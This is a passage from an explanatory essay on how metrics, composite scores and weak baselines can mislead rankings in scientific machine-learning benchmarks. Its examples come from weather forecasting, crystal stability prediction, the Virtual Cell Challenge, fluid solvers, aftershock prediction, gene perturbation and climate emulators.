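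The factor of two holds generally. If the possible outcomes have variance $\sigma^2$, predicting their mean has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2$, while a realistic forecast drawn at random from the same outcomes has $2\sigma^2$. The realistic forecast's RMSE is therefore 41% higher, even though it comes from the correct distribution.

Ranking weather forecasts by RMSE can put a blurred forecast above a realistic one. ECMWF's ensemble mean averages 50 forecasts into a map that resembles no actual weather. In *WeatherBench 2*, it still has a lower RMSE than ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast from about day two for pressure and temperature, and from about 12 hours for wind and humidity. The learned single-valued models have a lower RMSE than the ensemble mean for the first three to six days, after which the ensemble mean has the lowest. Developers trained these models to minimise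 an average error, such as the squared error, which encourages them to blur their forecasts.

Rain shows the problem most clearly, because it falls in small patches and most places are dry at any moment. *WeatherBench 2* therefore uses SEEPS (stable equitable error in probability space), which sorts each day into dry, light or heavy rain. The boundary between light and heavy varies with place and season so that light days are twice as common as heavy ones. The penalties depend on how often a place is dry. Where half of all days are dry, the formula gives these values:

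| Forecast | Dry day | Light rain | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Light | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Heavy | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

Under SEEPS, always forecasting the same category gives an average penalty of exactly 1, whichever category it is, so there is no advantage in always choosing a safe one. Suppose the storm counts as heavy rain and half a storm as light rain. The blurred forecast gets a penalty of 3 in the stormy cell and 1 in the dry one, for a total of 4. The sharp forecast gets no penalty half the time and 5.6 otherwise (4 for the missed storm plus 1.6 for the false alarm), so it averages 2.8 and now beats the blurred one. SEEPS doesn't guarantee realism either. Forecasting heavy rain in both cells would get a penalty of only 1.6, because the penalty for missing rare heavy rain is so much larger than the penalty for a false alarm.

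The same reversal appears in the benchmark's results. The blurrier models, including the ensemble mean, do worse than ECMWF's high-resolution forecast on SEEPS but better on RMSE.

An energy spectrum also measures blurring directly. It breaks a map into waves of different lengths and shows how much of the variation each length contributes, so a blurred map has too little energy at short wavelengths. The high-resolution physical forecast keeps roughly the same spectrum from the first day to the last, while the ensemble mean loses more energy as lead time grows, first from short waves and then from longer ones. For most variables, the learned models lose small-scale energy between six hours and three days and then level off, which matches the one to three days over which their developers had trained them to minimise error. For the height of the 500-hectopascal surface, they instead have too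 much small-scale energy. A forecast with a correct spectrum can still be bad, because it could have the right amount of variation at every wavelength and put every storm in the wrong place.

Averaging may also explain an error in GraphCast's winds. Its predicted wind speeds become too low as lead time increases, although its west–east and south–north components show no such bias. If a 10 m/s wind is equally likely to come from the west or the east, the average of the two is zero wind. Pangu-Weather's wind speeds do not have this bias.

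### Proper scores and the size of the ensemble

Squared error works as it should in the storm example, where (5, 5) is the mean of the possible outcomes and therefore has the lowest expected squared error. The best forecast under absolute error is the median, and other penalties favor other summaries of the possible outcomes. A metric becomes a problem when users need something other than the forecast it rewards. A probability forecast largely avoids this conflict because it can express everything the forecaster knows, provided the forecaster can't expect a better score by misreporting the probabilities.

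A score with that property is called proper. Let $S(P, y)$ be the penalty for issuing the distribution $P$ when $y$ occurs. The score is proper if, for every true distribution $Q$ and every alternative $P$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}[S(Q, y)] \le \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}[S(P, y)]$$

A scoring rule is strictly proper if only $P = Q$ minimizes the expected score. CRPS is strictly proper, and so is the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome coded as 0 or 1.

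Benchmark designers can easily invent an improper score by accident, one that rewards forecasters for reporting something other than what they believe. Suppose a benchmark scores each forecast by the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If the true chance of rain is 30%, a forecast of 30% scores 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58 on average, while a forecast of 0% scores 0.70. The Brier score ranks the two correctly, with an average penalty of 0.21 for the 30% forecast and 0.30 for the 0% forecast.

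The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability ranked some forecasts by an improper score, the parimutuel gambling score, which treats each probability as a bet against the other entrants. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) proved in *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules* that this score does not in general favour the true model, even on average. The direction of the bias depends on which other forecasts are being compared.

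Proper scores can still rank imperfect forecasts differently. Serafini and colleagues consider an earthquake with a true probability of 0.001. By the Brier score, a forecast of zero is better than any forecast above 0.002. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, gives a forecast of zero an infinite penalty if the earthquake occurs. For a system that issues public alarms, the logarithmic score seems safer, because false certainty can lead to deaths.

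Ensembles add a complication, because a small ensemble is only a rough sample of the distribution behind it. The simplest way to calculate CRPS divides the second term by $2M^2$ instead of $2M(M-1)$. This includes each member's zero distance from itself, which understates the spread and penalises small ensembles. In the storm example, members drawn from the correct 50/50 distribution would get these average scores per cell:

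| Members | Simple CRPS | Fair CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.75 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 2.75 | 2.50 |
| 50 | 2.55 | 2.50 |

The simple version scores the ten-member ensemble 8% worse than the fifty-member one, although both come from the same perfect model. *WeatherBench 2* uses the version with $M(M-1)$, which is called fair because it estimates the score the underlying distribution would get with unlimited members. But a user who receives only ten members has less information, so the simple version still measures the quality of the forecast that user receives.

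The fair version assumes that the members are independent draws, which an entrant can exploit if the ensemble is tiny. Any two-member ensemble with one member on each side of the truth scores exactly 0. In the storm example, an ensemble that always consists of −100 and +100 would therefore score better than the perfect forecast, which scores 2.5. Requiring more members prevents this particular exploit.

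### Post-processing every model in the same way

Most learned models that *WeatherBench 2* compares produce one value per place and time. Their developers can train them on the benchmark's error measure, but physical models can't be trained in the same way. Forecasting centres also statistically correct the output of physical models before publishing it, while benchmarks usually score the uncorrected output.

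Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, propose applying the same statistical correction to every model and scoring the result. For each model, they take all the pairs of forecast and outcome at one grid point. They then find the probability forecasts that give the lowest average CRPS, provided that a higher model output never leads to a lower predicted distribution. That lowest average is the model's potential CRPS.

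Only the order of a model's outputs affects this score. If a model's temperatures are all five degrees too high, or shrunk halfway towards the average, the correction removes the fault completely. In the storm example, the average forecast is always 5, and the correction turns it into a 50/50 distribution. The sharp guess is either 10 or 0, but the outcome is 50/50 in both cases, so with enough data the correction produces the same distribution. Both forecasts score 2.5, as they should, because neither contains any information about where the storm will hit.

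Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 cases and built four forecasts from the same underlying weather state. Each forecast is a strictly increasing function of any other, so all four contain the same information.

| Forecast | RMSE | Mean absolute error | Loss for the 90% quantile | Potential CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weather state itself | 10.00 | 6.21 | 5.27 | 3.52 |
| Mean of the outcome | 7.58 | 5.09 | 2.58 | 3.52 |
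| Median of the outcome | 7.75 | 5.00 | 3.08 | 3.52 |
| 90% quantile of the outcome | 12.46 | 9.79 | 1.43 | 3.52 |

Each of the first three metrics has a different winner, and potential CRPS finds no difference.

They then applied the method to *WeatherBench 2*, using runs of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that start from the same operational analysis as ECMWF's high-resolution physical forecast. GraphCast had the best score for surface pressure, two-metre temperature and ten-metre wind at every lead time from one to ten days, so its lead over the physical forecast does not come only from blurring or from training on the benchmark's metric. Pangu-Weather generally beat the physical forecast on pressure and wind but did worse on temperature. When the learned models started from ERA5 instead, the temperature ranking depended on which analysis was used as the truth.

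The method fits the correction to the same 730 or so forecasts that it scores, which makes the result slightly optimistic. It also treats each place, variable and lead time separately, so a model isn't penalized for moving a storm in impossible jumps. And it measures how useful a forecast could be after correction, while someone who uses the raw output still gets its biases. Gneiting and colleagues say that announcing one error measure in advance is better in principle, and they offer their method for cases where doing so would treat competitors unequally. The method seems most useful as a second column beside RMSE, because a model that leads on both probably has better information.

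### Small energy errors and false discoveries

An average error can also mislead when the user has to make a yes-or-no decision. Matbench Discovery tests how well models identify which of about 215,000 hypothetical crystals are stable enough to be worth studying further. A crystal is stable if no competing material, or mixture of materials, with the same overall composition has a lower energy. The benchmark uses density functional theory (DFT), a standard quantum calculation, to find the lowest competing energy, then subtracts it from the crystal's energy, in electronvolts (eV) per atom. About 33,000 of the crystals have a difference of zero or less and count as stable.

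If a crystal lies 0.02 eV above the threshold and a model places it 0.01 eV below, the error is 0.03 eV, but the prediction is a false discovery. If the model places another crystal at 0.20 eV when the true value is 0.50 eV, the error is ten times larger, but the model still correctly rejects it. Candidates are most concentrated near the threshold, so false discoveries from small errors are common.

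The benchmark therefore reports precision, the share of crystals predicted stable that really are, and recall, the share of stable crystals that the model finds. It combines them in the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

*A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) compares about twenty models on both kinds of measure. The "dummy" in the table predicts the average energy for every crystal and assigns labels at random for the classification scores.

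| Model | Mean absolute error, eV per atom | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy | 0.124 | 0.154 | 0.185 |
| CGCNN | 0.138 | 0.436 | 0.507 |
| CGCNN+P | 0.113 | 0.392 | 0.500 |
| M3GNet | 0.075 | 0.441 | 0.569 |
| eSEN-30M-MP | 0.033 | 0.804 | 0.831 |

CGCNN, a neural network that represents a crystal as a graph of atoms, has a larger average error than the dummy but almost three times its precision. Its estimates are poor overall, but they still separate many clearly stable crystals from clearly unstable ones. CGCNN+P, which trains on slightly distorted copies of each crystal, has a smaller error than CGCNN but also lower precision. Riebesell and colleagues attribute the lower precision to CGCNN+P's predictions bunching more tightly around zero, where a small error is enough to change whether a crystal is classified as stable.

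When stable crystals are scarce, a model can classify most crystals correctly and still produce mostly false discoveries. M3GNet correctly classifies about 80% of stable crystals and 81% of unstable ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, 154 are stable, and it finds 124 of them. But it also labels 158 of the 846 unstable ones as stable, so more than half of its 282 "discoveries" are false.

Newer models have mostly overcome this. On the Matbench Discovery leaderboard in late November 2026, the leading model, DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT, had an average error of 0.017 eV and a precision of 0.93. Close competitors can still change order depending on the metric. In Matbench Discovery's *Crystal Stability Prediction Metrics*, MatterSim has a smaller average error than ORB v2 (0.024 against 0.028 eV), but ORB v2 has the higher precision and F1. Precision is the better metric for choosing crystals to synthesise,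 while average error is more relevant to someone who needs the energies themselves.

### How entrants raised their scores in the Virtual Cell Challenge

In the 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge, metrics that looked reasonable one by one combined into a score that entrants could raise with absurd predictions. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, asked entrants to predict how the activity of about 18,000 genes in human stem cells changes when an experimenter suppresses one chosen gene. More than 1,200 teams submitted results. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* describes three metrics:

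- The perturbation discrimination score (PDS) asks whether the predicted effect of suppressing a gene is closer to its own true effect than to the true effects of suppressing other genes. A perfect match scores 1 and random guessing about 0.5.
- The differential expression score (DES) is the share of the genes that really changed that also appear in the prediction. As *PRiMeFlow* (2026) explains, a prediction that lists too many genes keeps only those with the largest changes.
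- The mean absolute error (MAE) averages the errors over all genes.

The organisers rescaled each metric so that a baseline, the average effect over all the suppressed genes in the training data, scored 0 and a perfect prediction scored 1. They replaced negative results with 0 and averaged the three:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} \max\left(0,\ \frac{m_k - b_k}{p_k - b_k}\right)$$

Here $m_k$ is the entry's value on metric $k$, $b_k$ the baseline's and $p_k$ the perfect value.

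PDS depends on the size of the predictions as well as their pattern. Suppose that suppressing gene A changes two measured genes by (4, 4), while suppressing gene B changes them by (1, −1). A model predicts (1, 1) for A, which has the right pattern but is too weak. Measured by the sum of absolute differences, this prediction is 6 away from A's true effect and only 2 away from B's, so it fails. Multiplying it by ten gives (10, 10), which is 12 away from A's effect and 20 away from B's, so it succeeds, even though its error has doubled and the scaling added no new information.

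Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score*, worked out why this happens with real data. For a prediction $\hat\Delta$ multiplied by $c$, the squared straight-line distances to the right effect $\Delta_A$ and a wrong one $\Delta_B$ differ by

$$\lVert c\hat\Delta - \Delta_A\rVert^2 - \lVert c\hat\Delta - \Delta_B\rVert^2 = \lVert\Delta_A\rVert^2 - \lVert\Delta_B\rVert^2 - 2c\,\hat\Delta\cdot(\Delta_A - \Delta_B)$$

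When $c$ is small, the first two terms dominate, and weak effects look close to everything. As $c$ grows, the last term dominates, and it depends on how well the patterns agree. The challenge summed absolute differences instead of squares, but the result is similar. When Liu and colleagues used measurements from another cell type as predictions, they got a PDS only slightly above 0.5 with either distance, but nearly 0.8 with cosine similarity, which compares patterns regardless of size. They argue that scaling is a property of the geometry and not a hack. That is partly fair, because scaling brings out real information about the pattern, but the submitted values then no longer describe a cell.

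MAE should have penalised the inflation, but flooring the MAE score at zero removed the penalty. Few entries could beat the baseline on MAE, so most lost no points by making it worse. The entrant nathanlapierre731428 reports in *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge* that the winning entry's MAE was more than 37 times the baseline's, and still the lowest in the top ten. Without the floor, the winning entry would have scored about −36 on MAE, while the other two metrics can add at most 1 each.

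Other tricks had even less to do with biology. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) describes how entrants greatly raised their scores by increasing the variance of their predictions or taking logarithms. Random data transformed in these ways sometimes beat the best models. *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans* (claudiachu99) reports that some teams submitted their untreated comparison cells as raw counts. DES compares an entrant's predictions with those cells, so a mismatch in scale can make unchanged genes appear to change.

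The scaling also gave the metrics unequal weight. According to lcmchris in *virtual cell challenge*, the baselines were 0.514 for PDS and 0.106 for DES. Each unit of raw improvement therefore added 1/0.486 ≈ 2.1 to the scaled PDS score but only 1/0.894 ≈ 1.1 to the scaled DES score, and the second-placed team designed its entry around this difference. DES also had a hidden ceiling. When nathanlapierre731428 split the real cells into two halves and scored one against the other, the DES was only about 0.39, or 0.32 after rescaling. Even a repeat of the experiment would therefore have scored far below "perfect".

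The organisers did not want to change the rules mid-competition, so they added a separate Generalist Prize, which ranked the 50 best final entries on seven metrics, including correlations between predicted and true changes. Altos Labs, a biotechnology company, won it with the best average rank. In the main competition, the winners combined neural networks with simple statistics of the training data. Although the tricks raised scores, Arc Institute points out that the winners still needed real biological signal to do well on DES.

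For the next round, Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) announced a new version of the scoring program, which averages six metrics, and a harder task in which entrants get no data on suppressed genes in the cell types tested. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the details from an entrant's perspective. A score of 1 now corresponds to a replicate of the real cells, so it is no longer out of reach. One of the new metrics measures error only on the genes that truly change, which should penalize inflated predictions.

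But the squared-error metric still scores 0 for any error beyond a fixed threshold. All the early entries from Wang and colleagues were beyond it, so the official score could not show whether a change had made the predicted sizes better or worse. After they started tracking the raw error themselves, they made the largest gain of their month-long campaign, from about 0.13 to 0.18 on a leaderboard with a median of 0.07. A lower floor, such as the −100 in the twelve-score framework for chaotic systems, stops one very bad prediction from deciding the total while still penalizing bad predictions.

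### Composite scores

Averaging several metrics requires choosing weights and a scale. For example, suppose three hypothetical models have skill scores out of 100 for temperature and rain. Model A scores 90 and 40, model B scores 60 and 65, and model C scores 20 and 70.

| Way of combining the two scores | A | B | C | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 65 | 62.5 | 45 | A |
| 40% temperature, 60% rain | 60 | 63 | 50 | B |
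| 5% temperature, 95% rain | 42.5 | 64.75 | 67.5 | C |
| Equal weights, after rescaling each metric so that the worst model gets 0 and the best 100 | 50 | 70 | 50 | B |
| Average rank (lower is better) | 2 | 2 | 2 | Three-way tie |

Any of the three can come first, although their forecasts are the same in every row. Rescaling by the best and worst entry also means that a new entry can change the order of the existing ones. Suppose a fourth model scores 20 for temperature and 0 for rain, no better than any of the others on either metric. Its rain score stretches the scale for rain, so A now averages 79 and B 75, and A overtakes B. Average ranks, which decided the Generalist Prize, can also change the order of two entries when a third joins or leaves. Scaling against a fixed baseline avoids this, which is a good reason to prefer it.

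Matbench Discovery's main ranking uses a composite score that is 50% F1 for discovery, 40% accuracy on heat conduction (which depends on how a crystal's atoms vibrate), and 10% accuracy of the predicted structure. The model eqV2 M has an F1 of 0.917, the 13th best of the 49 models listed, but does so badly on heat conduction that it ranks 42nd overall. GRACE-2L-MPtrj ranks three places higher with an F1 of 0.691. Of the crystals that eqV2 M predicts to be stable, 92% are stable, compared with 64% for GRACE-2L-MPtrj. A laboratory that used the overall ranking to choose between the two models for a shortlist of stable crystals would therefore choose the worse one. Users who know that the website lets them set their own weights can avoid this problem.

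*WeatherBench 2* publishes a scorecard instead of an overall ranking. The scorecard is a grid of variables and lead times in which each cell shows a model's error and its percentage difference from ECMWF's physical forecast. A reader can see, for example, that a model leads on pressure for the first week but trails on humidity. The scorecard still reflects a choice of what to measure, since the headline scores are global averages that do not single out heatwaves or cyclones. Developers can also easily advertise only the cells where their model wins, and a competition with a prize would still need a rule for choosing the winner.

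When a competition needs one winner, the organisers can fix the weights before anyone enters, publish every component beside the total, and report how much the weights could change before a different model wins. In the invented example, A beats B whenever temperature has more than about 45% of the weight. Readers who care mostly about rain then know that the official winner is the wrong model for them. A single ranking is safe for two models if one beats the other on every metric, because no positive weights can reverse their order.

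## Baselines that a new model has to beat

A new model can score best on every metric in a benchmark and still be less accurate than an older method that the benchmark left out. Benchmarks therefore include baselines, which range from predictions that need no modelling to the best method in use, and beating each one supports a different claim.

| Baseline | How it predicts | What beating it proves |
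|---|---|---|
| Persistence | The future equals the present | The model predicts change |
| Climatology | The average for the place and time of year | The model gets useful information from the current state |
| Simple statistical model | A formula with a few fitted numbers | The extra complexity improves accuracy |
| Best established method | Whatever specialists use now, run properly | The model is a candidate to replace it |

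The simple baseline that is hardest to beat depends on the lead time. In the invented temperature series from the worked example of a random split, each day keeps 0.8 of the previous day's value. Over $k$ days, persistence has an error variance of $2(1 - 0.8^k)$, while climatology's is always 1. The simple statistical model multiplies today's value by $0.8^k$, which is the best possible forecast for this series.

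| Typical error | 1 day ahead | 3 days ahead | 5 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0.63 | 0.99 | 1.16 |
| Climatology | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Simple statistical model | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Suppose a deep network matches the best possible forecast at five days. Its developers could truthfully report a mean squared error 34% lower than that of persistence, but the error would be 11% lower than that of climatology and the same as that of a formula with one fitted number.

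The baseline also has to produce the same kind of output as the model. For probability forecasts, *WeatherBench 2* uses a climatology that treats each of the 30 years from 1990 to 2019 as one member of an ensemble. If temperatures follow a normal distribution, an ensemble like this has a CRPS about 29% lower than a single forecast of the average, so a model can beat the average without using any information about today's weather.

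### Weak baselines for learned fluid solvers

The best established method is the hardest baseline to set up because running it well takes a specialist. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) measured how often researchers compare against weak baselines when they use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow and related problems.

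The review covered papers that compared the speed of a learned solver, or a stand-in for speed such as grid size, with that of a standard numerical method. The search began with the publication lists of known authors in the field, adding co-authors along the way until there were 258 names. It then went through every paper that cited either of two key works. This produced 358 candidates, of which 82 met the criteria by the cutoff of 1 April 2023. Of these, 76 claimed to beat the standard method, four reported losing to it, and two had similar or mixed results. The review left out weather and climate models, as well as physics-informed neural networks, which learn a solution by penalising violations of the equation. It excluded these networks because researchers already know that standard solvers are much faster on these problems.

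McGreivy and Hakim judged each of the 76 winning claims by two rules. The first is to compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal run time. A standard solver can trade accuracy for speed, and many papers timed a very accurate solver against a much less accurate network. In a typical two-dimensional simulation, a grid four times coarser in each direction has a sixteenth of the cells and often allows time steps four times as long, so the solver runs about 64 times faster. Without the first rule, this speedup could be mistaken for a better method when only the grid has changed. The second rule is to use a solver that is efficient for the equation being solved.

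Of the 76 papers, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule, although the reviewers gave a pass whenever they were unsure. Of those 60, 42 compared methods at unequal accuracy and 25 used an inefficient solver, including seven that did both. Another two papers were doubtful, and the remaining 14 had strong baselines and tended to report smaller gains.

The reviewers also repeated the comparisons in ten papers with a stronger baseline. These are six of the results:

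| Learned solver | Original claim | With a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier neural operator, two-dimensional flow | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| DeepONet, one-dimensional transport | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Flow solver with a learned component, two-dimensional flow | 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| Learned discretisation, one-dimensional Burgers' equation | 4–8 times fewer unknowns | 2–4 times fewer unknowns |
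| Physics-informed DeepONet, one-dimensional Burgers' equation | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Learned solver for Poisson's equation | 12 times faster | 35–500 times slower |

The stronger baseline beat the learned solver in seven of the ten cases. This proportion can't be generalized to the whole field, because McGreivy and Hakim concentrated on highly cited papers about one- and two-dimensional problems in regular shapes, where classical methods do very well. The Fourier neural operator's remaining advantage may also be partly due to hardware, since the network ran on a GPU and the stronger baseline ran on a laptop CPU.

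### Evidence of reporting bias

Weak baselines explain why so many comparisons favour machine learning, but not why so few papers report that it performed worse. In a separate sample of 232 abstracts that described results, McGreivy and Hakim found 220 with only positive results, 12 with both positive and negative results, and none with only negative results.

They also compared the 76 winning papers with 60 papers on physics-informed networks, whose authors must have noticed that their method was slower. Relative speed or cost was mentioned in the abstracts of 80% of the winning papers but only 8% of the physics-informed papers. Only seven of the 60 mentioned it anywhere. The 60 excluded eight papers that claimed a physics-informed network had won, but including them would raise the 8% to at most 19%. The two groups differ in method as well as in result, so the comparison can't isolate the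 effect of the result, but selective reporting is the most plausible explanation for such a large gap.

### Replies and a later audit

Before publication, McGreivy and Hakim asked each paper's authors to check its entry. They received 15 replies about 23 papers. Seven agreed and suggested improvements, two added information and six disagreed. McGreivy and Hakim changed seven entries as a result. In a published comment, *Envisioning better benchmarks for machine learning PDE solvers* (2024), Brandstetter accepted that fair comparison was a problem and called for stronger benchmark problems. Brandstetter had co-developed one of the ten solvers whose results did not hold up. *Numerical PDE solvers outperform neural PDE solvers* (2025) makes a similar complaint, that researchers had compared neural methods extensively with one another but not carefully with established solvers.

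The review did not cover solid mechanics. Yang and Wang (2026), in *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization*, have since audited a part of that field, the design of structures by deciding where to place material. They changed one element of the comparison at a time. For a model called Optimize Any Topology, on a grid of 256 by 256 cells, the speed-up shrank as follows:

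| Comparison | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Times in the original paper | 134 |
| Both original programs on one computer | 78.6 |
| Same classical algorithm, implemented efficiently | 18.6 |
| Classical program stopped once its design is as stiff, with no extra material | 3.5 |

The last figure is a best case for the classical program, because Yang and Wang found the stopping point after the runs, and an engineer would not know when to stop. A second model had been up to 10.8 times faster than its developers' classical program on the same computer, but it took 2.0 to 6.5 times as long as an efficient classical program to reach the same quality. Of six other methods, two kept their advantage, one lost most of it, one fell behind, and two could not be compared fairly.

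Yang and Wang also examined 28 published speed claims. Language models classified eight (29%) as lacking evidence of equal design quality, while the researchers counted 11 (39%) in their own review. Both shares are well below the 79% for fluids, but the fluids figure also counts inefficient solvers. The difference between the two counts shows that such percentages depend on the reviewer.

### Aftershocks: two parameters against 13,451

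In 2018, DeVries and colleagues trained a deep network to predict where aftershocks would occur. They divided the areas around 199 large earthquakes into about 131,000 cells and gave the network 12 numbers per cell, derived from the earthquake's change in stress. They measured how well the network ranked the cells using AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5. On the test earthquakes, the network scored 0.85, while Coulomb stress, the usual physical criterion, scored 0.58.

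Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, used logistic regression instead:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 x)}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of an aftershock in the cell, and $x$ is the logarithm of the sum of the stress components' absolute values. This model has two fitted parameters, $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$, while the network has 13,451, and both scored 0.85. Replacing stress with the distance from the fault and the average slip along it raised the simpler model's score to 0.86.

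The original paper compared its network with a respected theory, Coulomb stress, but not with a simple formula fitted to the same data. The network did outperform Coulomb stress by a large margin, but its depth was not the reason, since a single neuron could do as well.

The same omission was common in earthquake research. Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)*, surveyed 77 papers and found that only 47% compared the network with any baseline. Most of those used another machine-learning method, which the researchers may not have tuned as carefully as their own network. Only about eight papers used randomised data or a constant-rate model. These baselines are easy to beat because earthquakes cluster, so a model of aftershock clustering such as ETAS is a better test.

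### Gene perturbation: sums and averages

Several deep learning models predict how activating or suppressing a gene changes the activity of other genes. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven of them, including five foundation models pretrained on data from large collections of cells.

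The first test used data on 100 genes activated one at a time and 124 pairs activated together. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the other 62 pairs, in five random splits. The main baseline simply added the two separate effects. With $y_A$ and $y_B$ for the activity measured after activating each gene alone, and $y_0$ for untreated cells, its prediction is

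$$\hat{y} = y_A + y_B - y_0$$

The error was the straight-line distance between predicted and measured values for the 1,000 most active genes. All seven models had a larger error than the sum.

A sum cannot predict interactions, which are cases where a pair's effect differs from the sum of its two separate effects. The researchers found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 possible ones and tested whether the models could identify them. None of the models did better than a baseline that always predicts no change. The no-change baseline has some merit because it differs most from the sum where the separate effects are large, and in most of the real interactions the pair had a smaller effect than the sum.

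The second test measured how well the models predicted the effects of perturbing genes that were absent from the training perturbations. No deep model consistently beat the average response over the training set. When Roohani, Huang and Leskovec (2024) introduced one of the seven models in *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, they compared it on such genes with another deep model, a no-change baseline and a linear model built on a gene network, but not with the average. Only a linear model pretrained on a separate perturbation dataset consistently won in the new test, so relevant data seems to have mattered more than a complicated model.

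Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues mostly used default settings and capped fine-tuning at three days, so better tuning might have helped the deep models. They asked the original developers to review the code to reduce the risk of running the models badly. They kept their first version of the code for one model because its developers' correction lowered performance.

### How the deep models' defenders replied

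*Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) also reports a simple baseline that beat the leading deep models. *Systema* (Viñas Torné and colleagues, 2025) reports that averages performed about as well as three established models on ten datasets.

The main objection concerns the metric. Wu and colleagues (2024), in *PerturBench*, criticised several earlier comparisons for relying only on mean squared error. Their criticism applies less to the published study by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, which reached the same overall result with a correlation measure and other selections of genes. Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, argue that both metrics are often poor at separating good predictions from useless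 ones.

Suppose suppressing a gene changes the expression of 20 out of 1,000 measured genes by 1 unit each, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. Model A predicts no change. Model B predicts all 20 changes correctly on average, but its prediction for every gene has a random error of 0.25.

| Total squared error | All 1,000 genes | The 20 changed genes |
|---|---|---|
| A: no change | 60 | 20.8 |
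| B: correct changes plus random error | 102.5 | 2.1 |

When all genes are scored, the uninformative prediction does best because small errors on the 980 unchanged genes outweigh the 20 real effects. *Diversity by Design* (2025) proposes giving more weight to genes that respond, both in scoring and training. However, Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) point out in *Benchmarking perturbation predictions* that scoring only the changed genes removes all the negative examples, so a model could predict changes everywhere without penalty.

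Miller and colleagues checked 13 metrics on 14 datasets by scoring one prediction that should do well and another that should do badly. On the metrics that reliably separated the two, deep models beat the average, no-change and linear baselines, and sometimes the sum. Testing metrics this way is much better than searching for one on which a favoured model wins. The earlier results still matter, because a user who needs accurate values for the whole set of genes has reason to use the simple baseline. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* (2026), a review of the field, describes the question as open and recommends choosing the metric for the intended use.

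### ClimateBench: a straight line and natural variability

Climate models can take weeks to simulate one path of future emissions, so researchers train fast approximations called emulators. The ClimateBench benchmark trains them on simulations of several emission paths and tests them on the years 2080 to 2100 of a path left out of training. Follow-up papers described deep learning as the best method.

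Lütjens, Ferrari and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators*, entered linear pattern scaling, a technique from around 1990. One regression predicts the global temperature from cumulative carbon dioxide emissions. Another, fitted separately for each grid cell, predicts the local climate from the global temperature. The original ClimateBench paper had tried this technique, but used the true global temperature from the test data as input, so nobody could compare the result fairly with emulators that received only emissions. Lütjens and colleagues removed that advantage and compared the technique with ClimaX, the leading deep model. The scores are normalised errors in the local pattern, averaged over the test years:

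| Variable | Linear pattern scaling, about 28,000 parameters | ClimaX, 108 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.079 | 0.085 |
| Daily temperature range | 8.02 | 6.69 |
| Rainfall and other precipitation | 1.87 | 2.19 |
| Extreme precipitation | 2.25 | 2.68 |

The linear method won on three of four variables. When global averages and combined scores also count, each method won six of 12 comparisons.

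The result for precipitation was surprising because precipitation responds nonlinearly to warming in some places. Lütjens and colleagues suspected that the cause was natural variability, the fluctuations that occur without any change in emissions. ClimateBench averages only three simulations for each emission path, and averaging $n$ independent simulations reduces random fluctuations by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. Averaging three simulations therefore leaves 58% of the noise, while averaging 50 leaves 14%. A flexible network can fit a wet decade in the training data as if emissions had caused it, which a linear model can hardly do.

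To test this, they used another climate model with 50 simulations for each path. They trained both the linear method and a neural network on averages of 1 to 50 simulations, and scored them against the average of all 50. For local precipitation, the linear method was better with three simulations, the two were about equal with six, and the network was better with more. With all 50, the network's error was 5% lower. For local temperature, the linear method was better throughout, and its error was 27% lower with all 50.

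The network kept the settings from the original ClimateBench study, so tuning might have improved it, but the researchers ended its training when the test error stopped falling, which gave it a small unfair advantage. Some random sets of three simulations favoured the network on precipitation, so the benchmark's original ranking may have depended partly on which three it included.

### Post-processed forecasts as a weather baseline

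Weather benchmarks usually score the established physical model without its final step, a statistical correction (post-processing) that removes systematic errors, such as forecasts that are always too warm at night in a certain valley. A model trained on ERA5 learns part of this correction automatically, because training penalises any repeated difference from ERA5. Comparing it with uncorrected physical forecasts therefore mixes the advantage of predicting the weather better with that of being better adjusted to the reference data.

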